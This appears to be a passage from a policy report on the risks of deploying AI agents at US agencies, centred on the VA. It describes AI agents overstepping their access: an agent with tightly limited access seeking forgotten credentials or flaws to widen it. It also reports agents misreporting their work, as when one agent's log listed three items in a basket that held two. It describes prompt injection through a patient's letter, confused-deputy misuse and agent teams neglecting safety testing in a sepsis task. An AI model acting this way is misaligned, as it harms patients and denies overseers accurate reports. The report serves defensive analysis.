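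The mistake is possible because the model receives the agency's instructions and the veteran's letter as text in the same conversation. Well-designed database software can keep commands separate from the data that customers enter, but a language model has no equally firm barrier. Developers train models to give priority to the agency's instructions and treat outside material as untrusted, which makes the mistake less common but does not rule it out.

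Filters that look for suspicious instructions have the same weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, says that strong controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. A clinic also can't block every letter that contains an instruction, because patients send legitimate ones, such as "please cancel my Tuesday visit".

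The harm depends on what the agent can change. If it can change only the veteran's own appointment, staff have one wrong title to correct. With access to change the whole clinic's calendar, it could retitle every visit that day as a birthday party, and nurses wouldn't know which patients were coming for blood tests. An agent has excess permission when it can see or change more than its task requires. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.

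Excess permissions are easy to overlook because they cause no trouble on an ordinary day, so they can remain in place for years. People complain about a missing permission because it stops the agent's work at once.

A security team may also have trouble spotting the birthday party, because the agent logged in properly and made a change that its permissions allowed. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone has tricked into misusing its access. The six agencies warn that such a program's actions produce logs that look legitimate, which can delay discovery.

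### Why one data layer raises the stakes

Salesforce plans to join the VA's older systems in a single data layer that would give staff and AI agents a "complete, real-time view of each Veteran". The VA serves more than 17 million veterans, and their records include medical histories, benefit claims and family details.

If someone misleads an agent that can see only a clinic's calendar, the agent might reveal when a veteran has an appointment. An agent with access to the whole data layer might also reveal the diagnosis, the home address and the reason for a disability payment. If the agent can also write to the layer, a false entry could reach the people who decide claims. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent systems are attractive targets because of the information gathered in them.

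Joining the systems can also remove a useful check. When the calendar and the benefits files are separate, an agent needs access to each, and the person in charge of the benefits files may ask why a scheduling agent needs to read them. In a shared layer, one careless grant of access could expose both.

But old systems can be unsafe even when they are separate. Some may have weak logins or software that nobody updates, and staff who copy details from one screen to another make mistakes. A single layer gives the VA one place to set permissions and watch for unusual activity. The VA could also join the records without letting every agent see all of them. An agent that reschedules routine appointments, for example, rarely needs the benefits file.

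An agent with such a narrow view can't see that a caller is having chemotherapy, so it can't identify a slight fever as a possible emergency. This is another reason to send any caller who mentions a symptom to a nurse, who can open the full record.

### Flaws in products already on sale

Since 2025, security researchers have found serious flaws in AI assistants and agents from several large vendors. On the usual severity scale of 0 to 10, a score of 9 or more counts as critical.

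- In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw rated 9.3 that could have exposed an organisation's internal files and messages through Microsoft 365 Copilot; Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.
- In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which it rated 9.4, that could have exposed customer records; Salesforce restricted where its agents could send information.
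- In January 2026, AppOmni disclosed a flaw rated 9.3 that could have let an outsider act as a legitimate user of ServiceNow, whose software handles requests inside large organisations; ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts the previous October and said it knew of no misuse.

The Microsoft and Salesforce flaws involved prompt injection. The ServiceNow flaw was mainly a failure to check identity properly, and it was more dangerous because an impostor could also use the company's AI agents. An agency therefore has to guard against older kinds of attack as well as prompt injection.

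These disclosures don't show that the three companies' products are less safe than others. Large vendors attract more researchers, and a vendor that hosts its own software can fix a flaw for many customers at once. A small supplier may have no published flaws because nobody has looked for them. The scores don't account for what data each customer stores, so a flaw with the same score could do far more harm at a hospital than at a shoe shop.

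### Low-risk tasks only

CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, released the six agencies' guidance on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Twelve weeks later, Salesforce announced an agreement for agents to support patient triage at the VA and draw on a complete view of each veteran, both of which are hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive.

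The guidance is advice, so the VA did not break a rule by signing. Read literally, it would keep agents out of nearly all health administration, because even a clinic's name can reveal an illness. But the six agencies recommend giving an agent little access at first and expanding it in stages as the organisation learns how the agent behaves. A department that follows this advice would begin with opening hours and directions, and would need good evidence before it used an agent for triage.

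The agencies also suggest considering other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. For routine appointments, the VA could offer a web page that shows three open slots and lets the veteran pick one. The page wouldn't use a language model that a grandson's joke could mislead. The VA could save the agent for veterans who can't use the page or whose request doesn't fit it, since an agent is more useful to them.

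### Five defences for the appointment agent

When a task needs an agent, the agency can limit what the agent could do if misled. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several overlapping defences, so that if one fails, not everything is exposed.

Each agent should have its own identity and digital keys, and the agency should keep a list of approved agents and refuse access to all others. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August, describes how people often give an agent their own login instead. If a scheduler did this and the agent cancelled a visit, the calendar would show that the scheduler had cancelled it, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

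A separate identity shows which agent made a change, but an agent that has been misled still has a valid identity. It's also harder to record whom the agent was acting for and whether that person wanted the change. South (2025), in *The new frontier of authorization, authentication, and security*, lists this kind of delegated authority among the field's unsolved problems.

An agent should have **least privilege**, meaning only the access its task requires, and the software should check that access at every request instead of once at the start. Confining the appointment agent to the verified caller's own records is one such limit. A similar limit would have stopped the gym assistant from removing another customer. But the appointment agent must be able to cancel the caller's own visit to move it, so a misleading sentence could still make it cancel that visit. NIST also warns that an agent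 with tightly limited access may look for forgotten credentials or security flaws that would give it more access.

**Short-lived credentials.** Software often proves that it may use a system by presenting a token, a piece of data that works like a hotel key card. (These are not the tokens that vendors count when they charge for text.) Many tokens work for anyone who has a copy, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. If the agent's token covers one caller and expires when the call ends, a copy found the next day is useless. This protects against theft, but a misled agent can still do a lot of damage in the few minutes its token is valid.

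**Approval for irreversible actions.** The agencies advise organisations to sort an agent's actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that harm is and how easily staff could reverse it. People should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should not be able to change that decision. A routine booking may need no approval, since staff can move it back. But staff can easily restore a cancelled surgery slot only for an hour or so, and they can't restore it once another patient has accepted it. The VA could hold a cancelled slot until a clerk approves the change, although the slot might go unused if the clerk is slow.

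NIST warns that too many approval requests wear people down until they click "allow" without reading. One remedy is to have a person approve a plan covering several steps, so that the software asks again only when the agent departs from the plan. An approver also needs to know what the change will do, and a clerk learns almost nothing about that from a prompt such as "Update record?"

Staff should have a stop control that lets them interrupt an agent during a task, and the agencies recommend that agents stop and ask for help when they are uncertain. Software can also cut an agent's permissions automatically when the agent does something unusual, such as cancelling 40 visits in a minute. This matters because an agent can work faster than people can watch it. To stop an agent properly, the VA would have to take it off the phone line, revoke its credentials and cancel any queued changes. Staff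 would still have to restore the visits it had already cancelled and call the patients.

In October, the US government published further advice on stopping agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but the three agencies say they may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

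Their definition of a "control incident" is too narrow for a clinic. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise its operator's limits or security measures. An agent that obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction would fall outside the definition because its action was instructed. An agent that booked the wrong date by mistake would probably fall outside it too. A hospital that copied the definition into its own procedures would miss many of the events that harm patients.

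### The standards are unfinished

NIST has begun work on standards for agents, but most of it is still at an early stage. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised research and guidelines in February, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the guidelines as voluntary. An executive order of 29 September has since told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Newer documents therefore use the new term in their titles but cover the same kinds of software.

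Progress varies by subject:

- On access tokens, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on 15 September to help organisations keep them away from attackers. They apply to online services in general.
- On identity, a NIST centre asked in February what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity and how to withdraw its keys, in NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes a "potential" project. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued NIST's blog series on the subject in October.
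- On attacks, NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage. The public can comment until 18 December.
- On security controls, NIST plans "overlays", which adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to particular kinds of AI. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed those for single agents and groups of agents as proposals when NIST updated it on 20 October.

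The overlays matter most for authorisations, because FedRAMP takes its controls from the same catalogue. So far NIST has outlined only the overlay for predictive AI (software that forecasts or classifies), in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). An official who authorises an agent today has to work out how controls written for ordinary software and human users apply to it.

Agencies can improve security without waiting for the overlays. NIST's August post points out that established standards support narrow, short-lived permissions, and that many organisations don't use them. An agency whose staff still share passwords needs to fix that before it buys an agent.

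Testing is a harder problem because security tests are as sensitive to wording as other tests of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An official may therefore authorise an agent that passed a security test but would have failed if the letter used in the test had been worded slightly differently.

Even once the overlays are finished, the VA could not use them to check whether an agent picks the right date, because NIST is designing them to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The VA could require the results of its appointment tests in the same file as the security evidence, and refuse to authorise an agent that has passed only the security review. The official who signs the authorisation would need help from schedulers and clinicians to judge those results, and approval would probably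 take longer.

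## Can human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Agencies often promise that a person will check an AI agent's work. This could mean any of four things. A clerk might approve every action before it takes effect. The software might hold only risky actions, such as cancelling a surgery slot, for a clerk's approval. Staff might review a sample of actions afterwards. Or the agency might wait for complaints, which leaves the checking to patients and claimants.

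Ways of reviewing agents' actions differ greatly in the staff time they need. If a department's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, checking them all would take about 3,333 hours a day, or about 417 reviewers each working eight hours.

| Form of review | Actions checked per day | Full-time reviewers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 100,000 | 417 | Those a reviewer looks at and approves |
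| Approval of risky actions, if 5 per cent are risky | 5,000 | 21 | Also those in actions the software treats as routine |
| Review of a 1 per cent sample | 1,000 | 4 | Nearly all |
| Complaints | Only those people complain about | Depends on the complaints | Those nobody notices or has the energy to contest |

Two minutes may be too short for some work. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, the department would need about 940 reviewers to check everything.

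Review can also use up the time an agent was meant to save. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of the replies AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered, so staff had more to read.

If reviewers approve only risky actions, someone has to decide which actions count as risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a program that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second could bring on the fatigue that NIST warned about, even though it sounds safer. The paper models reviewers' fatigue and did not test people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same "approval fatigue" among people who have to use an agent and supervise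 it at once.

Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76 per cent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 100,000 actions a day, that gap would require 40 more reviewers.

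Approving or sampling actions also can't reveal an action the agent never took. If an agent fails to tell the schedulers about a missed appointment, as the software in Columbus did, reviewers have no action to check. They have a better chance of noticing the omission if they sample whole calls and ask what should have happened after each one.

### What a sample can find

If 1 action in 1,000 is wrong, the agents make 100 errors a day. A 1 per cent sample contains one of them on average, and none on more than a third of days. The other 99 or so errors stay in the calendar or the claims system, so sampling is a poor way to protect individual patients.

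A daily sample is a better way to measure how often the agent fails. After 20 working days, reviewers would have checked 20,000 actions containing about 20 errors. If they caught every error, they could estimate the true rate at between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 in 1,000. But they would be slow to notice a change. If a new model doubled the error rate, the daily sample would contain two errors on average instead of one, and two errors in a day could easily be chance.

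An agency can get more from the same reviewers by checking dangerous actions more often. It might review every closed referral but only a few of the reminders, and take larger samples after the model changes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors checked 4.7 per cent of 7,545 AI-drafted notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do. On a scale like this, a wrong visit title would count for less than a missed symptom.

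### The Agriculture Department's staffing problem

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a technology conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back.

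Rojas said he would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had managed its risks, analysed its networks and set up a protected zone between those networks and the outside. The department would also monitor the networks and tools continuously. He called for AI to be regulated, comparing it with railways and nuclear energy.

Rojas's conditions mostly concern security, so they would not reveal that an agent had misread a family's income. He was not proposing that agents decide who gets food aid, which his department funds.

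Other officials at the conference described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping people in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously, and the National Institutes of Health is building a system to apply its rules on data and spending. The State Department teaches new diplomats how AI tools should and shouldn't be used. These measures could prevent some errors, but they don't replace a person who checks whether a particular decision was right.

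Rojas has a point about approving every action, since few agencies could find 417 reviewers. Finding four to review a sample is much easier. For high-impact uses, OMB requires suitable human oversight regardless of staffing, so an agency that can't provide it has to give the agent less to do.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

Even an agency with enough reviewers has to deal with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefits work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food aid. The 31 who worked alone got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53 to 100 per cent.

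The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But a wrong suggestion lowered it by an average of 18 points, and by about two-thirds on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They also spent about as long on each question with a suggestion as without one, so they probably did little extra checking.

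These caseworkers help people apply for aid but do not decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A VA claims official might do better with the veteran's file open, or worse at the end of a long day.

Doctors make similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The researchers put errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, who scored 14 points lower than the others. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

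Another study is closer to what a clinic's reviewer would do. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

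Human reviewers may also fail to correct unfair advice. In an experiment run by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

The same problem appears when people supervise agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code had a defect that the basic automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases.

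Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that it was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found stronger effects used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) estimates that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the general public.

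Errors should be rarer in real work than in these experiments, which makes them harder to catch. The doctors in Pakistan who received faulty advice faced an error in half of their cases. A reviewer who checks 240 actions a day, with 1 in 1,000 wrong, would encounter an error about once every four working days. Dissanayake and colleagues saw people relax quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples were small, but a reviewer of a good agent would see hundreds of correct actions in a row.

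### When review worked

A study cited in *For the record* found that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Speech software often produces a word that makes no sense in the sentence, which a reader can spot, but omissions are harder to catch.

A warning beside doubtful advice can also help. In a trial with 72 doctors, half saw ChatGPT's advice alongside its general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of the advice's likely reliability in each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). The benefit could therefore be quite small, and the trial doesn't show how much each kind of warning contributed.

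The way a system presents its advice also affects how often reviewers accept its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it in about 30 per cent of cases if they saw its reasoning, and in 63 to 80 per cent if they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Those who saw only a brief answer also followed wrong advice about 30 per cent of the time or less, so seeing the reasoning did not help radiologists reject errors any more than seeing a brief answer did.

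*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from real care by doctors who had received an intake chatbot's report with notes by doctors who hadn't. It found no systematic difference, which is reassuring because it suggests that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. The comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught.

### What reviewers need

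Reviewers need time above all. Participants in the coding experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. A manager who tracks keystrokes could therefore mistake the most careful reviewers for idle ones.

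Reviewers need to see the original evidence, because they can't check an agent's account of its work if that account is all they have. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which one person asked a web-browsing agent to order pizza and side dishes. The agent's log showed three items in the basket, and the person believed it, but the basket held two. To check whether an agent rescheduled a patient's visit correctly, a reviewer should see the call recording, the doctor's instructions and the entry in the booking system itself.

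A clearer display may not be enough for reviewers to catch an agent's mistakes. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their display, 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse an action, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when correcting it took extra work. If a clerk can approve a booking with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the agency will end up with approved bookings that should have been rejected.

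Managers shouldn't penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the agent. A clerk with a target of 240 actions a day loses time on every refusal, and if a supervisor asks for an explanation only when the clerk disagrees, agreeing is safer. The experiments above did not include these pressures, so they may understate how often staff accept wrong answers at work. Supervisors could check some approvals as well as some refusals, since either could be wrong.

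**Planted errors** show whether review is working. The agency could slip 100 known mistakes into reviewers' work each month and count how many they catch. Software would cancel each mistake before it affected a patient. If reviewers catch 40 and also find 10 real errors, the work they checked probably contained about 25 real errors. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The agency should also show reviewers what they missed. In the coding experiment, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw their first results, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

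In a policy brief for ZEW, a German economic research institute, Walter (2023) argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. If an agency's reviewers catch 40 per cent of planted errors, it can't honestly present them as its main defence. It would have to give them more time, restrict the agent or find another way to check the agent's work.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

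Ordinary software can check an agent's bookings against the calendar and the doctor's dates, so an agency doesn't need AI for that. Language models could help with questions that have no fixed rule, such as whether a caller mentioned a symptom.

An AI checker can read every call and doesn't get tired. Suppose it flags 80 of the day's 100 errors but also 2 per cent of the correct actions. Reviewing the 2,078 flagged actions would take about nine people. Those actions would include 80 errors, compared with one in the random sample. But only about 1 flag in 26 would be a real error, so reviewers could come to expect false alarms. They would also need to sample the actions the checker had passed, because those would include the other 20 errors.

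The checker may also share the agent's weaknesses. If both use the same model, they may misunderstand the same accent, overlook the same symptom or be misled by the same hidden instruction in a letter. Using models from different companies should reduce this risk. The traffic light that helped doctors averaged the ratings of three models from different families.

Having more agents check each other does not necessarily make the result safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, one managing eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

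With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, software built by teams of agents caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than software built by single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found, often because it lay outside their part of the work. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

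Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, helped more, though not with every model. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with written safety requirements. In the sepsis task, most of the lead's benefit came from testing more and from finding and fixing more problems. This suggests that an AI checker should be responsible for the whole result, such as whether the patient has the right appointment, not just one step.

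The experiment does not show that an AI supervisor can catch a phone agent's mistakes. The agents were building software and writing business proposals, not handling patients' calls, and all of them used Claude models. No people supervised them, so the results can't show whether an AI safety lead works better than a human one. Srinivasan and colleagues also judged teams by whether they were as cautious as a single agent, which may itself not be cautious enough for a hospital. The VA could learn more by having an AI checker and its own clerks review bookings with the same planted errors, and counting how many each one catches.

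## What records let an outsider check what an agent did?

A reviewer who doubts a booking made today can call the veteran or check the clinic's calendar, but an investigator a year later has only the records someone kept. The VA has already failed to keep adequate records of how staff used simpler software, since it could not identify which patient records they had written with AI.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends an audit trail that links the user's request, the data, the tool calls, any human approval and the final action in "one recoverable chain". Rules for vehicle software already require this kind of tracing. The paper identifies no equivalent rule for agents in power grids, robots or communication networks, and predicts that the first will probably follow an accident.

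### One appointment, field by field

Suppose a doctor wants to see a patient again within two weeks. The patient phones to move the visit, and an AI agent books a slot two months away. The patient falls ill in the meantime, and an investigator wants to know why the agent booked the visit so late.

| Field | What the log might hold | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The recording and the agent's transcript of it | Whether the patient asked for a date that late |
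| Data read | The doctor's instruction, as it stood during the call | Whether the instruction was there to follow |
| Model and settings | The exact model, and the version of the agency's instructions | Which other calls the same set-up handled |
| Tool calls | Each search or booking command, and the system's reply | Whether earlier slots were full or the agent never searched for them |
| Change made | The calendar entry before and after | What staff should restore |
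| Permission used | The agent's own identity, and whose records it could open | Whether the agent or a clerk made the change |
| Reviewer | Who approved the change and what they saw, or "none" | Whether anyone checked |
| Outcome | Whether the visit took place, and any complaint | Whether the change did harm |

If the data field is missing, the investigation can reach the wrong answer. The doctor may have typed the two-week instruction into the patient's record an hour after the call, but an investigator who sees it there now could conclude that the agent ignored it. If the log shows only that the agent opened the record, the investigator can't tell whether the agent was faulty or the instruction was late. The clinic might then spend months adjusting the agent while its doctors go on entering instructions late.

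*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry for a single tool call, including the version of the access policy that allowed it. The paper suggests protecting privacy by storing a hash (a short code computed from a text) in place of the text. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a document is the one the agent read, but can't recover a lost document from it. In this case the hash would help only if the clinic had kept the earlier version of the record.

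An outsider can also lose track of what happened when one agent hands work to another, for example when an intake agent passes a call to a scheduling agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the first agent's identity, the task, the permission, the time and the result at every handover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping such records consistent. On a commercial platform, either the vendor or the agency could run that software, so they should agree on who is responsible before the first call.

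Someone who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes logs that accept new entries but no edits. In these logs, a hash links each entry to the one before, so a deletion leaves a visible break. NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents can't alter. These safeguards don't help if the software never recorded an event.

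A model's explanation of a decision is not proof of how it made that decision, because it writes the explanation as it writes everything else, by producing likely text. It might say it chose the later date because the doctor's instruction allowed it, although the tool calls show that it never opened the instruction. The Singapore Consensus recommends keeping the reasoning text that agents produce while they work, which can give investigators a lead. To test that lead, they could replay the call in a sealed copy of the system, several times with the two-week instruction and several times without it. If the agent books the same late date either way, the instruction probably made no difference. Investigators can run this test only if they know which model and settings to load.

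### The National Archives memorandum

Federal agencies may destroy official records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memorandum of 21 August, advises agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. AI material can become a record if, for example, the agency relies on it in a decision, uses it for official business, shares it or builds it into its own systems.

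A National Archives memorandum lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. In all five, a person asks for text and then decides what to do with it. An agent that moves an appointment has little in common with these uses, because it changes an official system directly. The memorandum allows for more guidance as new uses appear.

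An agent's log probably counts as a record under the memorandum's test, because the agency uses the agent for official business, connects it to its systems and relies on what it does. The National Archives also reminded agencies that their record-keeping must protect the rights of the people affected and allow proper scrutiny by Congress.

Other passages in the memorandum could lead an agency to the opposite conclusion. According to the memorandum, information that AI creates and an outside platform "passively" retains is not necessarily the agency's until someone downloads it or captures it in an agency system. Its examples are ChatGPT and Claude, but session logs that stay on Salesforce's servers might also fit the description. An agency could answer that contractors working on its behalf can also make federal records. The memorandum's list of likely records includes audit trails that an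 agency "captures and uses" for official business, such as investigations. On a narrow reading, a log is not a record until someone needs it, so it may be deleted before a patient complains.

Even logs that count as records may not be kept for long. The National Archives lets agencies destroy "transitory" records early, but only if they need them for a short time, generally under 180 days, and don't need them as evidence of decision-making. A log that explains why a visit was moved should therefore not qualify. "Intermediary" records, which staff use to create a later record, are a bigger worry, because an agency could treat the agent's searches and drafts as steps towards the final calendar entry and keep only the entry. The schedule, as reproduced by the Department of Energy (2026), limits this category to records that do not document "significant decisions or actions", but an official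 might well consider one rescheduled visit insignificant.

The Energy Department used to keep intermediary records until the final record existed or staff no longer needed them, whichever came later. In an August update to its *GRS FAQ 5.2* (2023), the department switched to destroying electronic ones at 180 days. Audits can take much longer. The VA inspector general's review of automated survivors' claims covered decisions up to August 2024 and came out in 2026. Under a 180-day rule, staff would have destroyed the last of the electronic intermediary records by early March 2025 unless someone had told them to keep them. The Energy Department's rule doesn't bind the VA, but another agency could choose a similar one.

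Agent logs could also fall into a category meant for passwords and log-ins. Washington Headquarters Services' *1600 Series General IT Management*, a records schedule used in the Defense Department, lists "audit trail files" among the system-access records that staff destroy "when business use ceases".

The memorandum does not force any agency to lose evidence. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that each agency has the main responsibility for deciding what is a record. The VA could declare agent logs to be records from the moment the software writes them, copy them out of the vendor's platform, and keep them at least as long as a patient or claimant can still challenge the result. It would have to do this before launch, because logs could otherwise be deleted before anyone classified them.

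### What the public inventories disclose

Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks for each tool's purpose, expected benefits, outputs, stage of development and vendor, and asks whether the tool is high-impact and whether it uses personal information. For high-impact tools in full use, OMB also asks about required risk practices, such as testing.

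Most of these risk questions are multiple choice. An agency reports that it tested a tool, but not what the tests found. OMB doesn't ask for error rates, incidents, the number of people affected or the actions an agent may take. Agencies don't have to answer the risk questions for pilots, even those that serve real patients. They may also report 20 common uses as a group, including "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails". If an agency didn't consider sorting patients' emails high-impact, it could perhaps report that work under the same heading as sorting office mail.

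Agencies may withhold details that the law protects, but not to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. They may also remove identification numbers from the public version, which makes a tool hard to follow from year to year. Published figures for the growth in AI use also differ, because they start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses, an increase of 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 per cent.

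Brookings also found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact tools in use lacked some of the required risk information. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their lists around OMB's April deadline for high-impact uses, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. An outsider would need a saved copy of the old list to notice these changes.

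The VA's latest inventory, published in late January, has 367 entries. MeriTalk counted 138 in use, 21 pilots, 136 in development or purchase and 72 retired. The VA labelled 215 of the 367 high-impact, Military Times reported. That is about half of the federal total that Brookings counted, so the VA applies the label more readily than most agencies. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the VA had given more detail the year before about managing risks.

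At least two entries describe agents, and neither was in use. One, AICES, is an "agentic AI tool" that indexes veterans' health and service records, including evidence about how severe a condition is and whether service caused it. The VA expects it to reduce unnecessary medical exams (Nextgov/FCW, *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*, 2026). The other is a "clinical AI agent" for the new health record, which should save clinicians time on paperwork during visits (Nextgov/FCW, *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*, 2026). The descriptions Nextgov/FCW quoted give each agent's purpose, but not which steps it may take without a person or whether it can change a record. The Salesforce agreement came six months later, so the agents it covers may not appear until the next inventory.

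The figures the VA does publish can be hard to interpret. The department reports 98.12 per cent accuracy for the software that fills in toxic-exposure memos, which has helped with more than 181,000 forms. If that is the share of forms without a mistake, about 3,400 forms had at least one. If it is the share of answers that were correct, and each form has many answers, the number of forms with a mistake could be several times higher.

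### Watching an agent after launch

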